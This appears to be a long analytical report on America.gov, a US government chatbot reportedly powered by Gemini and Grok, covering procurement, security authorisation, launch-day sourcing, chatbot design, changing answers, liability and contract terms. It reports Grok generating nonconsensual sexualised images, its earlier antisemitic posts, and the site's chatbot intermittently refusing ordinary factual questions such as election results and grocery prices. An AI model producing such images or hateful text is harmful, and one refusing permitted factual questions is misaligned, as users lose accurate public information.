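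The study contains little information about Google or xAI. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a companion article by Dawson, Denford and Desouza published by IBM, gives Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as examples of the firms that dominate the market. These are mostly contractors that build or advise on whole systems, and some of those systems may well contain a model from Google or xAI.

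Low prices also make spending a poor guide to how widely the government uses Gemini and Grok. An agency that gives Gemini to 50,000 people for 47 cents adds almost nothing to federal spending. Even the full $200 million that the Pentagon could pay xAI under the 2025 contract would be about 0.2% of the potential total.

By March 2026, the Executive Office of the President, which houses the National Design Studio, had only one AI contract in the study's data, worth less than $300,000. The study ended six months before America.gov launched, so it would not include a later purchase for the site.

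### Objections to Grok in 2026

At the start of 2026, complaints about Grok shifted from its text to its images. It had let users make sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent, which led to protests in many countries. Hegseth, visiting a SpaceX site in Texas in mid-January, confirmed that the Pentagon would go ahead with Grok anyway, according to International Business Times UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract*. In the same announcement, he criticised AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", a remark that turned out to be aimed at Anthropic. His argument was about military usefulness and did not address the complaints about the images.

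By early February xAI also faced "mounting regulatory scrutiny" over the images, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). When SpaceX prepared to sell shares, it had to tell investors that it expected hundreds of millions of dollars in legal costs from lawsuits and investigations involving xAI and Grok, as TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* reported. The total, which is not an admission of wrongdoing, covers disputes over copyright and privacy as well as faked images.

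America.gov answers questions in text, so a fault in Grok's image tools would be unlikely to show up there. The worry about xAI's judgment is more relevant to a government website, because for the second time in about six months the company had released something that produced plainly unacceptable results in public.

Grok's clearance for classified networks also revived Senator Warren's question about how xAI had won its Pentagon contract. According to The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk's xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*, the administration had never publicly addressed the overlap between Musk's White House role and his ownership of xAI.

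The government's fullest defence of Grok came in a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres. In a brief filed on 15 June, the Justice Department argued that cutting off the power would threaten national security because the military relied on xAI's technology. In a supporting sworn statement, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Project Maven, a military targeting programme, was using Grok, and he praised Grok's effect on efficiency.

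An AFP report on the case, published by Space War, was headlined *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. In the statement, Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, but the passages AFP quoted do not specify what Grok contributed. They do show that by June 2026 the government was telling a court that it needed Grok, less than a year after the GSA had reportedly dropped plans to offer it.

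When Grok joined GenAI.mil in August, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that having several models would keep the department from becoming dependent on one supplier. xAI and SpaceX did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

### FedRAMP status at the launch of America.gov

Gemini's security status was fairly clear. In August 2025 a Google spokesperson told FedScoop that the individual features of Gemini for Government had FedRAMP High authorisation, but that Google was still working out how the new package as a whole would comply. The GSA's description of the deal in November 2026 again included Google Cloud products authorised at that level. An agency that used Gemini through those products could rely on an existing security review.

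Grok's FedRAMP status is harder to establish. The version in the 2025 OneGov deal apparently did not yet meet FedRAMP's standards, and in its August 2026 announcement the Pentagon mentioned only Grok's Impact Level 5 accreditation. Impact Levels build on FedRAMP's controls, but the Pentagon grants them for its own use. A civilian agency such as the GSA can use the Pentagon's evidence but would still have to make its own decision.

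Grok could have qualified in other ways, such as by running inside another company's authorised cloud or through a GSA review specifically for America.gov. Which of these applies, if any, depends on which version of Grok the site uses and where it runs. A clearance for "Starshield AI's Grok for Government" on a military platform does not automatically cover a different version of Grok on a public website.

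## 29 September 2026: who said which models the site uses

The evidence that America.gov uses Gemini is stronger than the evidence for Grok. Google announced its own role on launch day, and Joe Gebbia, whose studio built the site, confirmed it. The evidence for Grok is a statement from Gebbia and a repost by Elon Musk.

### Google's announcement

Kelly's post appeared on Google's company blog at 10:15 a.m. Washington time, about two and a half hours before Axios and FedScoop reported on the launch. Google called itself "a technology partner for the launch of America.gov" in the headline, and said in the summary that the aim was to use Gemini to help 100 million people get federal services faster. It went further in the page's title, which browsers show in the tab: "Google Gemini powers new America.gov portal".

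Google's post is good evidence that the site used Gemini at launch, because Google would have been very unlikely to claim a role it did not have in a project the president was unveiling the same day. The post is weaker evidence of how much the site relied on Gemini. "A technology partner" allows for other partners, while "Gemini powers" could suggest there are none.

The figure of 100 million, roughly three in ten US residents, may be a forecast or an estimate of how many people use the services the site covers. It cannot be a count of the site's users, because the site had only just opened.

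In its summary, Google also says it is partnering "with America.gov", which is a website, so the summary identifies Google's customer no better than the headline does. The post's web address refers to Google Public Sector, the subsidiary that sells to governments.

Google's role received more publicity at Google Public Sector's annual summit on 20 October. GSA Administrator Ed Forst, whose agency operates the site, discussed America.gov there, according to *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’* (Will, 2026). He appeared with Karen Dahut, the subsidiary's chief executive, and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud.

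Google also launched Gemini for government services at the summit. It described the product as "agentic", meaning that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. America.gov had already been running for three weeks, so the site probably did not launch with this product. The product could suit the applications and renewals that the site is due to offer in 2027, but this is only a guess based on Google's description.

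### Gebbia's statement and Musk's repost

Gebbia told The Wall Street Journal and CNBC that the site used both models. Scribner, citing both outlets, wrote that America.gov "uses Grok and Gemini to power its AI features". Stan, citing CNBC, wrote that the two models "power" the site. Both are paraphrases, so "power" may be the reporters' word and not Gebbia's.

Gebbia is a good source because he leads the team that built the site, was speaking in his official role, and named a supplier whose record was likely to attract criticism. But both outlets were reporting what he told them, so they count as one source. On launch day, FedScoop wrote more cautiously that the chatbot "reportedly leverages Gemini and Grok".

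Grok's role is much less clear. The launch coverage does not explain how the site divides work between the two models. The site's AI features include written answers, voice input and the reading of uploaded PDFs. Grok could write half of the answers, handle just one of these features, or serve as a backup if Gemini fails, and Gebbia's statement as reported would still be accurate.

Public Citizen has objected to Grok's false and bigoted text. Those objections apply directly to America.gov if Grok writes answers about Medicare or voting, but would matter far less if the site used Grok only to turn speech into text.

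The GSA's 2025 safety tests covered Grok 3 and Grok 4 and would reveal little about a later version. If America.gov uses a later version, the GSA would have needed to run new tests.

At 3:42 p.m. on launch day, Musk reposted a message from @cb_doge, an X account that regularly promotes Musk and his companies. The message read "Grok is helping power America .gov" and also mentioned Gebbia, so the account probably got the news from the same interviews. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026), a short item on an investor news site, reproduced the repost and gave its view count as more than 330,000.

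Musk's repost adds some support to Gebbia's account because, as head of SpaceX, he was in a position to know whether the message was true. But he had an obvious interest in spreading good news about Grok, and a repost is not a company announcement. It doesn't include Grok's version, its role or the name of the business supplying it. It is still the closest thing to a confirmation from xAI in the launch-day coverage.

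| Company | What it supplies | Who has said so | What the launch coverage leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Google, in Kelly's post; Gebbia | Version, price, where the model runs, share of the work |
| xAI | Grok | Gebbia; Musk, by reposting the news | The same four points, and which SpaceX business is the supplier |

These statements describe the site as of 29 September. The studio could have dropped either model since then or changed how much work each does without the public noticing.

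### What the site tells its users

The America.gov homepage, shown in a screenshot in Stan's article, offers simple answers from official government sources with the help of AI, but the site does not prominently identify whose AI it is. In the part of its press release that Scribner quoted, the White House promised "an up-to-date answer" to any question and did not mention a supplier.

The privacy notice above the chat box refers to "AI providers". The plural fits Gebbia's account of two suppliers, but it could also be standard legal wording or include a company that only handles speech.

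The government assures users on a page about how the site works that "the accuracy of our answers is never influenced by third parties." This is probably meant to rule out influence from advertisers or other outside interests. It is wrong if taken literally, because Google and xAI are third parties and the quality of their models affects whether an answer is accurate. A model can misread a correct page, leave out an exception, or combine two rules that apply to different people.

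The links to official pages are a better safeguard for most users than the name of a model would be. Someone who wants to know a filing deadline can check it on the agency's page. The names would be more useful to people who study the site's answers as a whole, such as journalists and researchers, because they could compare any errors with each model's known faults. Asking the chatbot which model it uses is unreliable, since language models sometimes misidentify themselves and operators can tell them not to discuss the subject.

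A sentence naming the two suppliers would fit easily on the page about how the site works. Google had publicised its role and Gebbia had told the press about both models, so the names were public by the afternoon of the launch.

### How "uses Grok and Gemini" became "the engine behind America.gov"

News reports differed in which company they named and in how large a role they gave it.

| When (Washington time) | Source | Wording |
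|---|---|---|
| 29 September, 10:15 a.m. | Kelly, page title | "Google Gemini powers new America.gov portal" |
| 29 September, 12:44 p.m. | FedScoop | "reportedly leverages Gemini and Grok" |
| 29 September, 12:46 p.m. | Scribner | "uses Grok and Gemini to power its AI features" |
| 29 September, 2:37 p.m. | Oberoi, headline | "Google is helping power it" |
| 29 September, 3:42 p.m. | Musk's repost of @cb_doge | "Grok is helping power America .gov" |
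| 29 September, after the repost | 24/7 Wall St. | "now the engine behind America.gov" |
| 30 September | Stan | "runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok" |

Oberoi named only Google in his article for the technology site Android Authority, nearly two hours after Axios and FedScoop had named both models. He linked to Google's post and quoted America.gov, and seems to have relied mainly on those two sources. That would explain why he left out Grok, since Google was promoting its own product and America.gov did not prominently identify any model. Oberoi also called America.gov a "Google-backed platform". That description, which is stronger than those in Google's headline and summary, could lead readers to think Google had helped pay for the site.

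The Associated Press article *Trump touts America.gov, but its AI answers undercut many of his statements* (Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert, 2026) opened with the chatbot's replies about the 2020 election and the Pentagon, and attributed them simply to "artificial intelligence". The reporters could test those replies without knowing which model had written them. Naming both companies would not have shown readers whether Grok or Gemini had contradicted the president.

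Grok's reported role grew as the news spread. Gebbia had named both models. @cb_doge mentioned only Grok in the part of the message that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, but kept the word "helping". 24/7 Wall St. dropped that word from its headline and called Grok "the engine behind America.gov" in the text. The item doesn't mention Gemini, and it describes Gebbia as an official "involved in the rollout", no longer as the source of the claim.

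Other details in the item are unreliable. It tells investors that xAI's "private-market valuation" does not yet reflect the news, but xAI was by then part of SpaceX, a publicly traded company. It also says that Grok's place on the site is visible to every American who uses it, although a visitor could easily use the site without learning that Grok was involved.

"Grok powers America.gov" and "Gemini powers America.gov" can both be true if each model does part of the work, but either sentence alone misleadingly suggests that one company got the whole job. Stan avoided this by naming both models, citing Gebbia, and adding separately that Google had confirmed its part.

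## How one chatbot can use two companies' models, and why its answers changed

A public-service chatbot is usually a chain of programs, only one of which is the language model. The U.S. government has not published the design of America.gov, but services that answer questions from a fixed set of documents tend to work alike. Canada's government began testing one, called AI Answers, in the summer of 2025. According to Canada.ca (2025), it gives short, plain-language replies drawn only from government websites, with links to them.

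### From the question to the answer

Suppose a user asks how to replace a Social Security card. In the usual design, the question first goes through a filter, which may be a list of banned phrases or a small model that sorts questions by subject. The filter blocks abuse and anything outside the service's purpose, but lets this question through.

The next step is retrieval, a search of the documents for passages that may contain the answer. The operator has normally cut the pages into short passages beforehand and turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search program does the same to the question and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. For a question about a lost card, it might pick passages from two Social Security Administration pages, one about applying online and another about proof of identity.

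The model then receives the system prompt, the passages and the question as one long text. The system prompt might include instructions to use only those passages, keep the answer short and give no legal advice. The model writes a draft, which another program may check before the user sees it, for example to make sure that every link leads to a page in the search results.

| Step | Who usually controls it | What is public about America.gov |
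|---|---|---|
| Filter | Operator | The site offers no campaign or party information; how it enforces this is unknown |
| Retrieval | Operator, sometimes with a cloud company's search product | Answers come from about 29,000 official websites |
| System prompt | Operator | No published text |
| Model | Model company | Gemini and Grok, versions unknown |
| Check of the draft | Operator | Nothing |
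| Answer with links | Operator | Links to sources; the site may store a response for up to two hours |

The model company usually supplies only one of these steps, though it is the hardest to build. The company's training also affects how readily the model declines sensitive requests, and many companies add adjustable safety filters to their APIs. Google may have supplied more than that, because its Gemini for Government package includes a tool for searching an organisation's own files. Google could therefore be running the search even for answers that Grok writes.

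Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent a rule, but the answer depends on which pages the search finds. Governing, a magazine for state and local officials, warns that with general assistants such as ChatGPT, public policy "becomes whatever an AI system can retrieve most easily". America.gov reduces this risk by using only official sites, but 29,000 sites are bound to include some outdated or contradictory pages. The right page may also depend on facts the user has not mentioned, which is probably why the site, as Scribner noted, encourages people to include their "dates, state, and circumstances".

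### How Gemini and Grok could divide the work

The site's builders could have combined the two models in at least four ways, which would divide the work between the companies very differently.

The operator could use a small program to send each question to one model or the other, based on subject, difficulty or price. Grok might get questions about recent events and Gemini those about forms, or the program might split questions at random to compare the results. Either company's model could then handle anything from a tiny fraction of the questions to nearly all of them, and the operator could change the split at any time.

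They could also keep one model as a fallback for when the other fails or takes too long. The backup might then answer well under 1% of questions in a normal week, and far more during a rush, such as the hours after a presidential launch.

In another common design, one model drafts the answer and the other checks the draft for claims that the retrieved passages don't support. The second model could block the draft or send it back. Every answer would use both companies' models, and the government would pay for both.

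Finally, each model could handle different features. Gemini might write the answers while Grok turned speech into text, or the reverse. If a company's model handled only voice, its share of the work would depend on how many people spoke instead of typing, and it would have little influence on the answers' content.

Builders often mix these designs, and the government has not disclosed which of them America.gov uses. Gebbia's statement can also be read more loosely. Legum (2026) wrote in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, a newsletter article citing Bloomberg, that the team had developed the site "with the assistance of" Gemini and Grok, which could include help writing the site's code. This reading is less likely because most other reports said the two models power the site, but it would make a company's role in the answers even smaller.

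### The Associated Press test

Associated Press (AP) reporters asked the chatbot about several subjects on the morning of the launch. ABC News published their findings by noon in *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026).

Asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot said official federal sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome, although there had been isolated crimes and prosecutions. Asked about Trump running in 2028, it cited the 22nd Amendment, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and noted that Trump had already won twice. It called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, using the department's legal name. It attributed recent warming largely to greenhouse gases from human activity.

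The reporters also checked Trump's claim in his launch speech that he was the first president to forgo a salary. The claim was wrong, and the chatbot listed George Washington, Herbert Hoover and John F. Kennedy as earlier examples. The list was slightly inaccurate, because Washington offered to serve without pay but eventually took the salary that Congress set.

All of these answers could come from a model with no political leaning. A model that must rely on official pages will generally repeat them, and many federal pages on elections, climate and the Constitution are older than the current administration or record facts that the administration cannot change.

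The chatbot's answers changed while Trump was still speaking. When the reporters asked about the 2020 election again, it replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same response when they asked whether Trump had been impeached or had any felony convictions.

Other journalists saw the answers change more than once over the next day and a half. Legum got an answer about grocery prices on Tuesday morning and a refusal that afternoon, but by evening the chatbot was answering such questions again. Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that on Wednesday morning it refused to answer questions about the 2020 election, the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and Barack Obama's birthplace, though a colleague in Arkansas still got an answer about the election. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking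 Trump* (2026), says the chatbot refused to answer a question about fraud in the 2020 election on the same day that it rejected Trump's claim about record inflation under Joe Biden.

| When (Washington time) | Who asked | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | AP | 2020 election, third term, Pentagon, climate, presidential pay | Answers |
| 29 September, morning | Legum | Grocery prices | Answer |
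| 29 September, during Trump's speech | AP | 2020 election, impeachment, felony convictions | Refusals |
| 29 September, afternoon | Legum | Grocery prices | Refusal |
| 29 September, evening | Legum | Similar questions | Answers |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Lotz | 2020 election, 6 January, Obama's birthplace | Refusals |
| 30 September, time not given | Lotz's colleague in Arkansas | 2020 election | Answer |
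| 30 September, time not given | AFP | Fraud in 2020; inflation | Refusal; answer |
| 30 September, about 4:45 p.m. | Lotz | 2020 election, 6 January, Obama's birthplace | Answers |

### Why the answers changed

A new filter or an edited system prompt would explain such a quick change. The operator can change either in minutes without asking Google or xAI, whereas retraining a model takes far longer. Grok's posts in July 2025 had shown how much a few lines in a system prompt can affect a chatbot's behaviour.

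The wording of the refusals also suggests that they come from the operator. The chatbot told Lotz that "I only answer questions about U.S. government services and official information". A general-purpose model has no such limit by default, so the phrase almost certainly comes from instructions written for this site. The site also appears to have special replies for particular phrases. Stan reported that anyone who types "play Minecraft" gets a rewritten version of the poem that ends the video game, with the player as a "constituent". A model would be unlikely to produce that from government web pages unless someone on the team had planned it.

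However, site-specific wording shows that a rule against politics existed, but not that anyone added it during Trump's speech. The rule may have been there from the start, with the model applying it unevenly. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, gave Lotz this explanation. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a borderline "too political" question one time and refuse it the next.

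Chance alone is a poor explanation for the refusals if the attempts were independent. Lotz asked three questions on Wednesday morning, an editor in New Jersey asked the same three, and all six attempts were refused. If each attempt had a 50% chance of refusal, that would happen one time in 64. But the editor may have received stored copies of Lotz's refusals. In that case only three attempts were independent, and the chance of three refusals is one in eight, which is not very surprising.

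Nesting also offers stored answers as an explanation. The site looks them up by a hash of the question, and even a small change in wording usually produces a different hash. Someone who typed exactly the same words as an earlier user might therefore get the earlier reply, but a reworded question would get a new one. This could account for some of Wednesday's mixed results. Another of Lotz's colleagues, in Florida, got different responses to two versions of the election question.

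Storage is a weaker explanation for what the AP saw, because it tends to keep an answer the same. If the reporters repeated their question word for word within two hours, the site should have been able to return the first reply. A refusal would then suggest that a filter acted before the site retrieved the stored copy, or that someone had cleared it. It isn't certain that the reporters repeated the question exactly. The headings in The New Indian Express' *Trump touts 'America.gov'* (2026), another copy of the AP story, give the subjects of the questions but not their wording.

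Nesting also suggested that Gemini and Grok may treat the same question differently. Google stopped its consumer Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections in 2024, so such a difference is plausible, although the versions on America.gov are unknown. This explanation only works if both models write or check answers. In that case, the replies could have changed without anyone changing the settings. If the site uses one model as a backup, heavy traffic during the launch could have sent more questions to it, and it may have applied the rule more strictly.

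Two other explanations seem unlikely. One is that a model company updated its model, but it would have had to make and reverse the change more than once in two days. The other is that the operator removed pages about the election from the search, but the chatbot would then probably have replied that it found nothing, without mentioning politics.

The operator probably tightened the rules during the launch event and loosened them later that day. Wednesday's refusals may reflect another adjustment, and chance and stored answers may also have made the responses inconsistent. An operator may also apply a new setting to a few servers at a time, so users in different places briefly get different versions.

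The reason for such a change is harder to establish than the mechanism. Legum called it censorship. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) presents a deliberate change as fact in its headline, but its summary, citing a fact check by CNN's Daniel Dale, says only that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot.

A service site has ordinary reasons to avoid political argument, but these refusals went further than America.gov's stated limits on campaign and party information. Obama's birthplace and the price of groceries are matters of official record, and the site had answered questions about both on its first day. A filter written in a hurry could easily have blocked such questions by accident, which would also explain why the site later answered them again.

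The White House neither confirmed nor denied a change. On launch day an unnamed official told Dale that the site would "continue to be updated" and that the president and the administration "have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). The second remark suggests that officials disliked the answer, but it is not an admission that they had altered it. The GSA did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the site's guardrails, meaning the rules and filters that limit its replies. The chatbot told Axios that it could not share its "internal instructions".

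Rumman Chowdhury, founding director of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that the answers could be varying by chance, but that the guardrails could also be pushing them towards what the president or his party wants. The GSA could settle the question by publishing the system prompt with a dated list of changes.

### How accurate the answers are

The launch-week tests were mostly about politics, and the chatbot did fairly well on political questions when it answered them. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted by The Straits Times, found that it "generally provided evidence-based answers backed by government records", even when these contradicted the administration.

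Legum compared several of the chatbot's answers with Trump's recent claims. Trump said that the United States had required 72 vaccine injections for children. The chatbot answered that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues guidance for clinicians, and that combined vaccines reduce the number of injections. Trump also claimed that tens of thousands of farms went bankrupt under Biden, while the chatbot gave a figure of 139 bankruptcies in 2023. That figure does not measure every farm failure, because it covers only one year and only Chapter 12, which is meant for family farmers and fishermen, but it is far too low to fit Trump's claim.

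Journalists chose these questions because they expected a conflict with the president, so the results are weak evidence of how well the site explains Medicare enrolment or passport rules, which is its main purpose.

Gounder (2026), a physician and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 health questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, and found both correct and incorrect answers. She pointed out that the health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. On launch day, Kennedy had said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". A chatbot that relies on official pages cannot be much better informed than those pages, and an accurate summary of them will repeat any errors they contain.

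Earlier tests of Gemini and Grok are a poor guide to the site. *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a *BMJ Open* study that tested both and three other chatbots in February 2025. About half of the answers were inaccurate or incomplete. Those general chatbots were more than a year and a half older than America.gov and did not have to base their answers on official pages. Even a current comparison would be of limited use without details of which versions the site runs and what instructions they receive.

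### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

A user has no reliable way to tell whether Gemini or Grok wrote a reply. The site does not label its answers, and both models would probably get the same instructions and retrieved passages, which would make their answers more alike. Researchers could run many questions through each company's API and compare the style of the results with that of the site's answers. But they would have to guess the model versions, the system prompt and the retrieved passages, and a second model might have edited the text. At best they could estimate which model was more likely to have written a large set of answers.

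Knowing which model wrote a wrong answer would not always identify the cause. Suppose the chatbot tells someone they can replace a Social Security card online when they have to visit an office. The agency's page may be out of date, or the search may have found the rule for a different group of applicants. The model may have overlooked an exception in the right passage, or left it out because the system prompt required a short answer. Of these, only the overlooked exception is clearly the model company's fault, and even then the operator chose the model and decided how thoroughly to check its drafts.

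To trace such an error, the GSA would need a record of the question, the passages and the model used. This may be difficult because the site's privacy promises limit what it and the AI providers keep. Those limits protect people who ask about illness or debt, but a user who later discovers a mistake may have no proof as a result, unless they saved a copy of the answer.

The GSA operates the site, so it is the natural place for the public to direct a complaint, but it will not necessarily compensate a user for a loss. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder had relied on outdated advice from a Navy personnel office about how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The Supreme Court ruled that the bad advice did not entitle him to payments the law did not allow.

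Some programmes make exceptions. Social Security, for example, can sometimes backdate a claim if a person failed to apply because one of its own officers or employees misinformed them. The GSA's chatbot is not an officer or employee of Social Security, so it is uncertain whether someone who relied on America.gov would qualify.

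## October to December 2026: which contract pays for the models, and under what rules

If a model on America.gov gives a bad answer or its maker keeps a user's question, what the government can do about it depends on the terms under which it obtained the model. Neither the White House nor Google explained those terms at the launch. Will later reported on Google's federal sales, on 20 October and 18 November, but named no contract, order or price for America.gov.

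These reports cannot replace the award records, but searching those records for "America.gov" or "National Design Studio" could miss the purchase if an official added it to a cloud contract years older than the website.

Who signed the contract also affects what the public can find out. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a contract from the GSA, though the agency can be slow to answer. White House offices that only advise the president are exempt from the act. The National Design Studio might claim this exemption, but it has built a national website, so it would have trouble arguing that it only advises.

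The GSA, or a company acting for it, has probably agreed special terms with the AI providers, whatever the price. According to the site's privacy notice, the providers do not retain prompts or responses, whereas companies that sell API access often keep prompts for a few weeks to detect abuse unless a customer arranges otherwise.

### Orders under the OneGov deals

Both companies had a OneGov deal in force at the launch. Google's $0.47 price is for tools used by an agency's own staff, so Google is unlikely to have meant it to cover questions from the whole country.

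The deal's 20% cloud discount is a more plausible route, especially as the deal also includes Google's "AI platform and tools", according to Will.

xAI's deal is a poorer fit. A national chatbot would almost certainly exceed the usage limits of the 42-cent product, so if the GSA used this deal for America.gov, it probably paid for an upgrade.

### Orders through another company

The GSA may not have dealt with either company directly. Google did not hold its own schedule contract in 2025, so an order for Gemini may well have gone through a reseller.

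Cloud companies also sell other companies' models. Microsoft and Oracle began offering Grok in 2025, and their cloud customers can use it without signing anything with xAI. Gemini could also be supplied through the GSA's own USAi platform.

All of these arrangements are common and lawful. But if the GSA's contract is with a reseller or a cloud company, the GSA may have to enforce its terms through that company, and Google or xAI would be bound only by the terms it had passed on to them.

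### A sole-source award, and the Anthropic comparison

If Gemini and Grok both power the site, as Gebbia said, the GSA would find it harder to justify a sole-source award. Neither model looks irreplaceable unless each does a job that the other cannot.

The agency could instead argue that the launch date made the need urgent, but poor planning is not a legal reason to skip competition. It could also rely on the public interest, but the head of the agency would then have to make a written finding and notify Congress at least 30 days before the award.

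Three weeks after the launch, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave a disputed example of such a justification. On 19 October it announced on SAM.gov that it intended to buy Claude from Anthropic without open competition (FedScoop, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, 2026). HHS had given Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, after Anthropic's $1 offer, and the extended offer was due to end on 31 October.

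HHS called the purchase a "limited continuity of services award". It would last until the department had run a competition and chosen several AI suppliers. HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, such as drafting, summarising and data analysis, because Claude belongs to Anthropic and the department needed to continue its existing Claude service.

This reasoning is close to circular, because only Claude can meet a need defined as "more Claude". Jessica Tillipman, the procurement specialist who had warned about dependence on OneGov products, told FedScoop that the notice described fairly general chatbot services and appeared to admit that HHS depended on Claude. Tillipman summed up the department's attitude as "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going".

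HHS had also shown that it could switch models. Earlier in 2026, after Trump's ban on Anthropic, the Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini. The day after the notice, Google said HHS was already using the company's new product for government services.

The award could still make practical sense, because without it HHS might have to move its workforce to another assistant for a few months and then again after the competition. A short extension could cost less than two moves, even if HHS should have started the competition earlier.

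The GSA announced new terms for Claude eight days after the notice. Agencies now get 40% off usage charges with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). HHS could presumably use this discount for its interim purchase, but a lower price does not explain why other suppliers could not compete.

Tillipman could criticise the HHS award because the department had published its reasons. If the GSA or the studio gave Google or xAI a sole-source contract for America.gov, there should normally be a similar document giving the reasons.

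### Models supplied free of charge

Google calls itself a "partner", which could mean that one or both companies supply their models for free, though the law makes this harder than it may seem.

The Antideficiency Act forbids federal agencies from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies involving human life or property. Congress wanted to stop agencies from accepting unpaid work and later asking Congress to pay for it. The GAO interprets the ban narrowly, so an agency can generally accept a company's services if the company agrees in writing beforehand never to ask for payment. The GAO has approved contracts with a price of zero.

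An agency also needs a law that lets it accept gifts, because free goods give it more resources than Congress provided. The GSA has such a law, but it covers only unconditional gifts of property. Access to a model over the internet looks more like a service, and a gift would hardly be unconditional if the company expected publicity or later orders in return.

Free technology has some precedent in government. In 2009 the GSA negotiated special terms with YouTube, Flickr and other websites so that agencies could open free accounts. But those accounts were free for everyone, while companies normally charge for heavy use of a leading model through an API.

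A nominal price avoids much of this difficulty, since the agency pays something and both sides have a contract. That may be one reason AI companies charged agencies cents instead of nothing. Free service from a company with other business before the government could also raise conflict-of-interest questions, even if the contract were lawful.

The most likely arrangement for Gemini is an order for cloud services, priced by use, which the GSA could have placed under an existing contract. The arrangement for Grok is harder to guess because xAI's own cheap deal is very poorly suited to a public website.

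### What the answers might cost

A public chatbot's running costs can be far from $0.47. Model companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge separately for the text a model receives and the text it produces.

The example makes three assumptions:

- People ask 10 million questions a month. That is slightly more than one question a year from each of the 100 million people Google hopes to help.
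- The model receives 5,000 tokens for each question, mostly retrieved passages and the system prompt, and writes 400 tokens in reply.
- One model answers every question, at the company's ordinary list price from September 2025. The versions on America.gov are unknown, and newer models may cost more or less.

The model would receive 50 billion tokens a month and write 4 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro costs $1.25 per million tokens received and $10 per million written, so the incoming text would cost $62,500 a month and the answers $40,000.

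| Model | List price per million tokens received / written | Cost per month | Questions that $0.47 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | $0.20 / $0.50 | $12,000 | About 390 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 / $2.50 | $25,000 | About 190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 / $10 | $102,500 | About 46 |
| Grok 4 | $3 / $15 | $210,000 | About 22 |

Over a year, the total would be between $144,000 and about $2.5 million, and the choice of model affects it more than the discount does. Google's 20% discount would reduce the monthly bill for Gemini 2.5 Pro to $82,000, but switching to Flash would save far more.

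The chatbot's design also affects the cost. Many models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and companies usually bill for it as written text. Another 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question would almost double the cost of Gemini 2.5 Pro, to $202,500 a month. Reusing stored answers would reduce the bill, and having a second model check each draft would increase it.

These are small sums for a national government service, but even the cheapest case far exceeds the $15,000 micro-purchase threshold in a year, and an agency may not split an order to stay under it. If the government pays anything like these prices, there should be a record of the spending. If it pays only cents, one or both companies are probably absorbing a cost of this size.

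### What the GSA AI clause requires

On 28 September, the day before America.gov opened, the GSA updated a memo that set out new contract terms for buying AI. The agency issued the terms as a "class deviation", a formal departure from its published regulations, which let contracting officers use them immediately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The terms took effect on 19 October, and the GSA still plans to turn them into a permanent regulation after another round of public comment.

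According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot or similar software that handles government data, but not when a contractor only uses AI internally. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including a supplier's standard user agreement.

The clause is mainly about protecting data. The GSA's first draft, from March 2026, defined government data as all of the model's inputs and outputs. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, that draft prohibited suppliers from using the data to train or improve their models. The trade news service PubKGroup described a similar ban in the revised draft of June. Will's account of the later changes does not say that the GSA dropped the ban, so it probably survived. The final version lets hosting and support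 companies see only as much of the data as their work requires.

A public chatbot fits this definition a little awkwardly. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary, the June draft protected content submitted to the model "by the Government". On America.gov, a member of the public writes the question and the government's software passes it to the model. The GSA would probably regard the question as government data for that reason, but saying so in the contract would be safer.

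Suppliers must also tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and must report within seven days any material change that increases bias, weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. Under the seven-day rule, xAI would have to report a change like the one that preceded Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 if it made that change to a government product. A week is a long time for a website that answers the public, although the government can suspend a model at any time.

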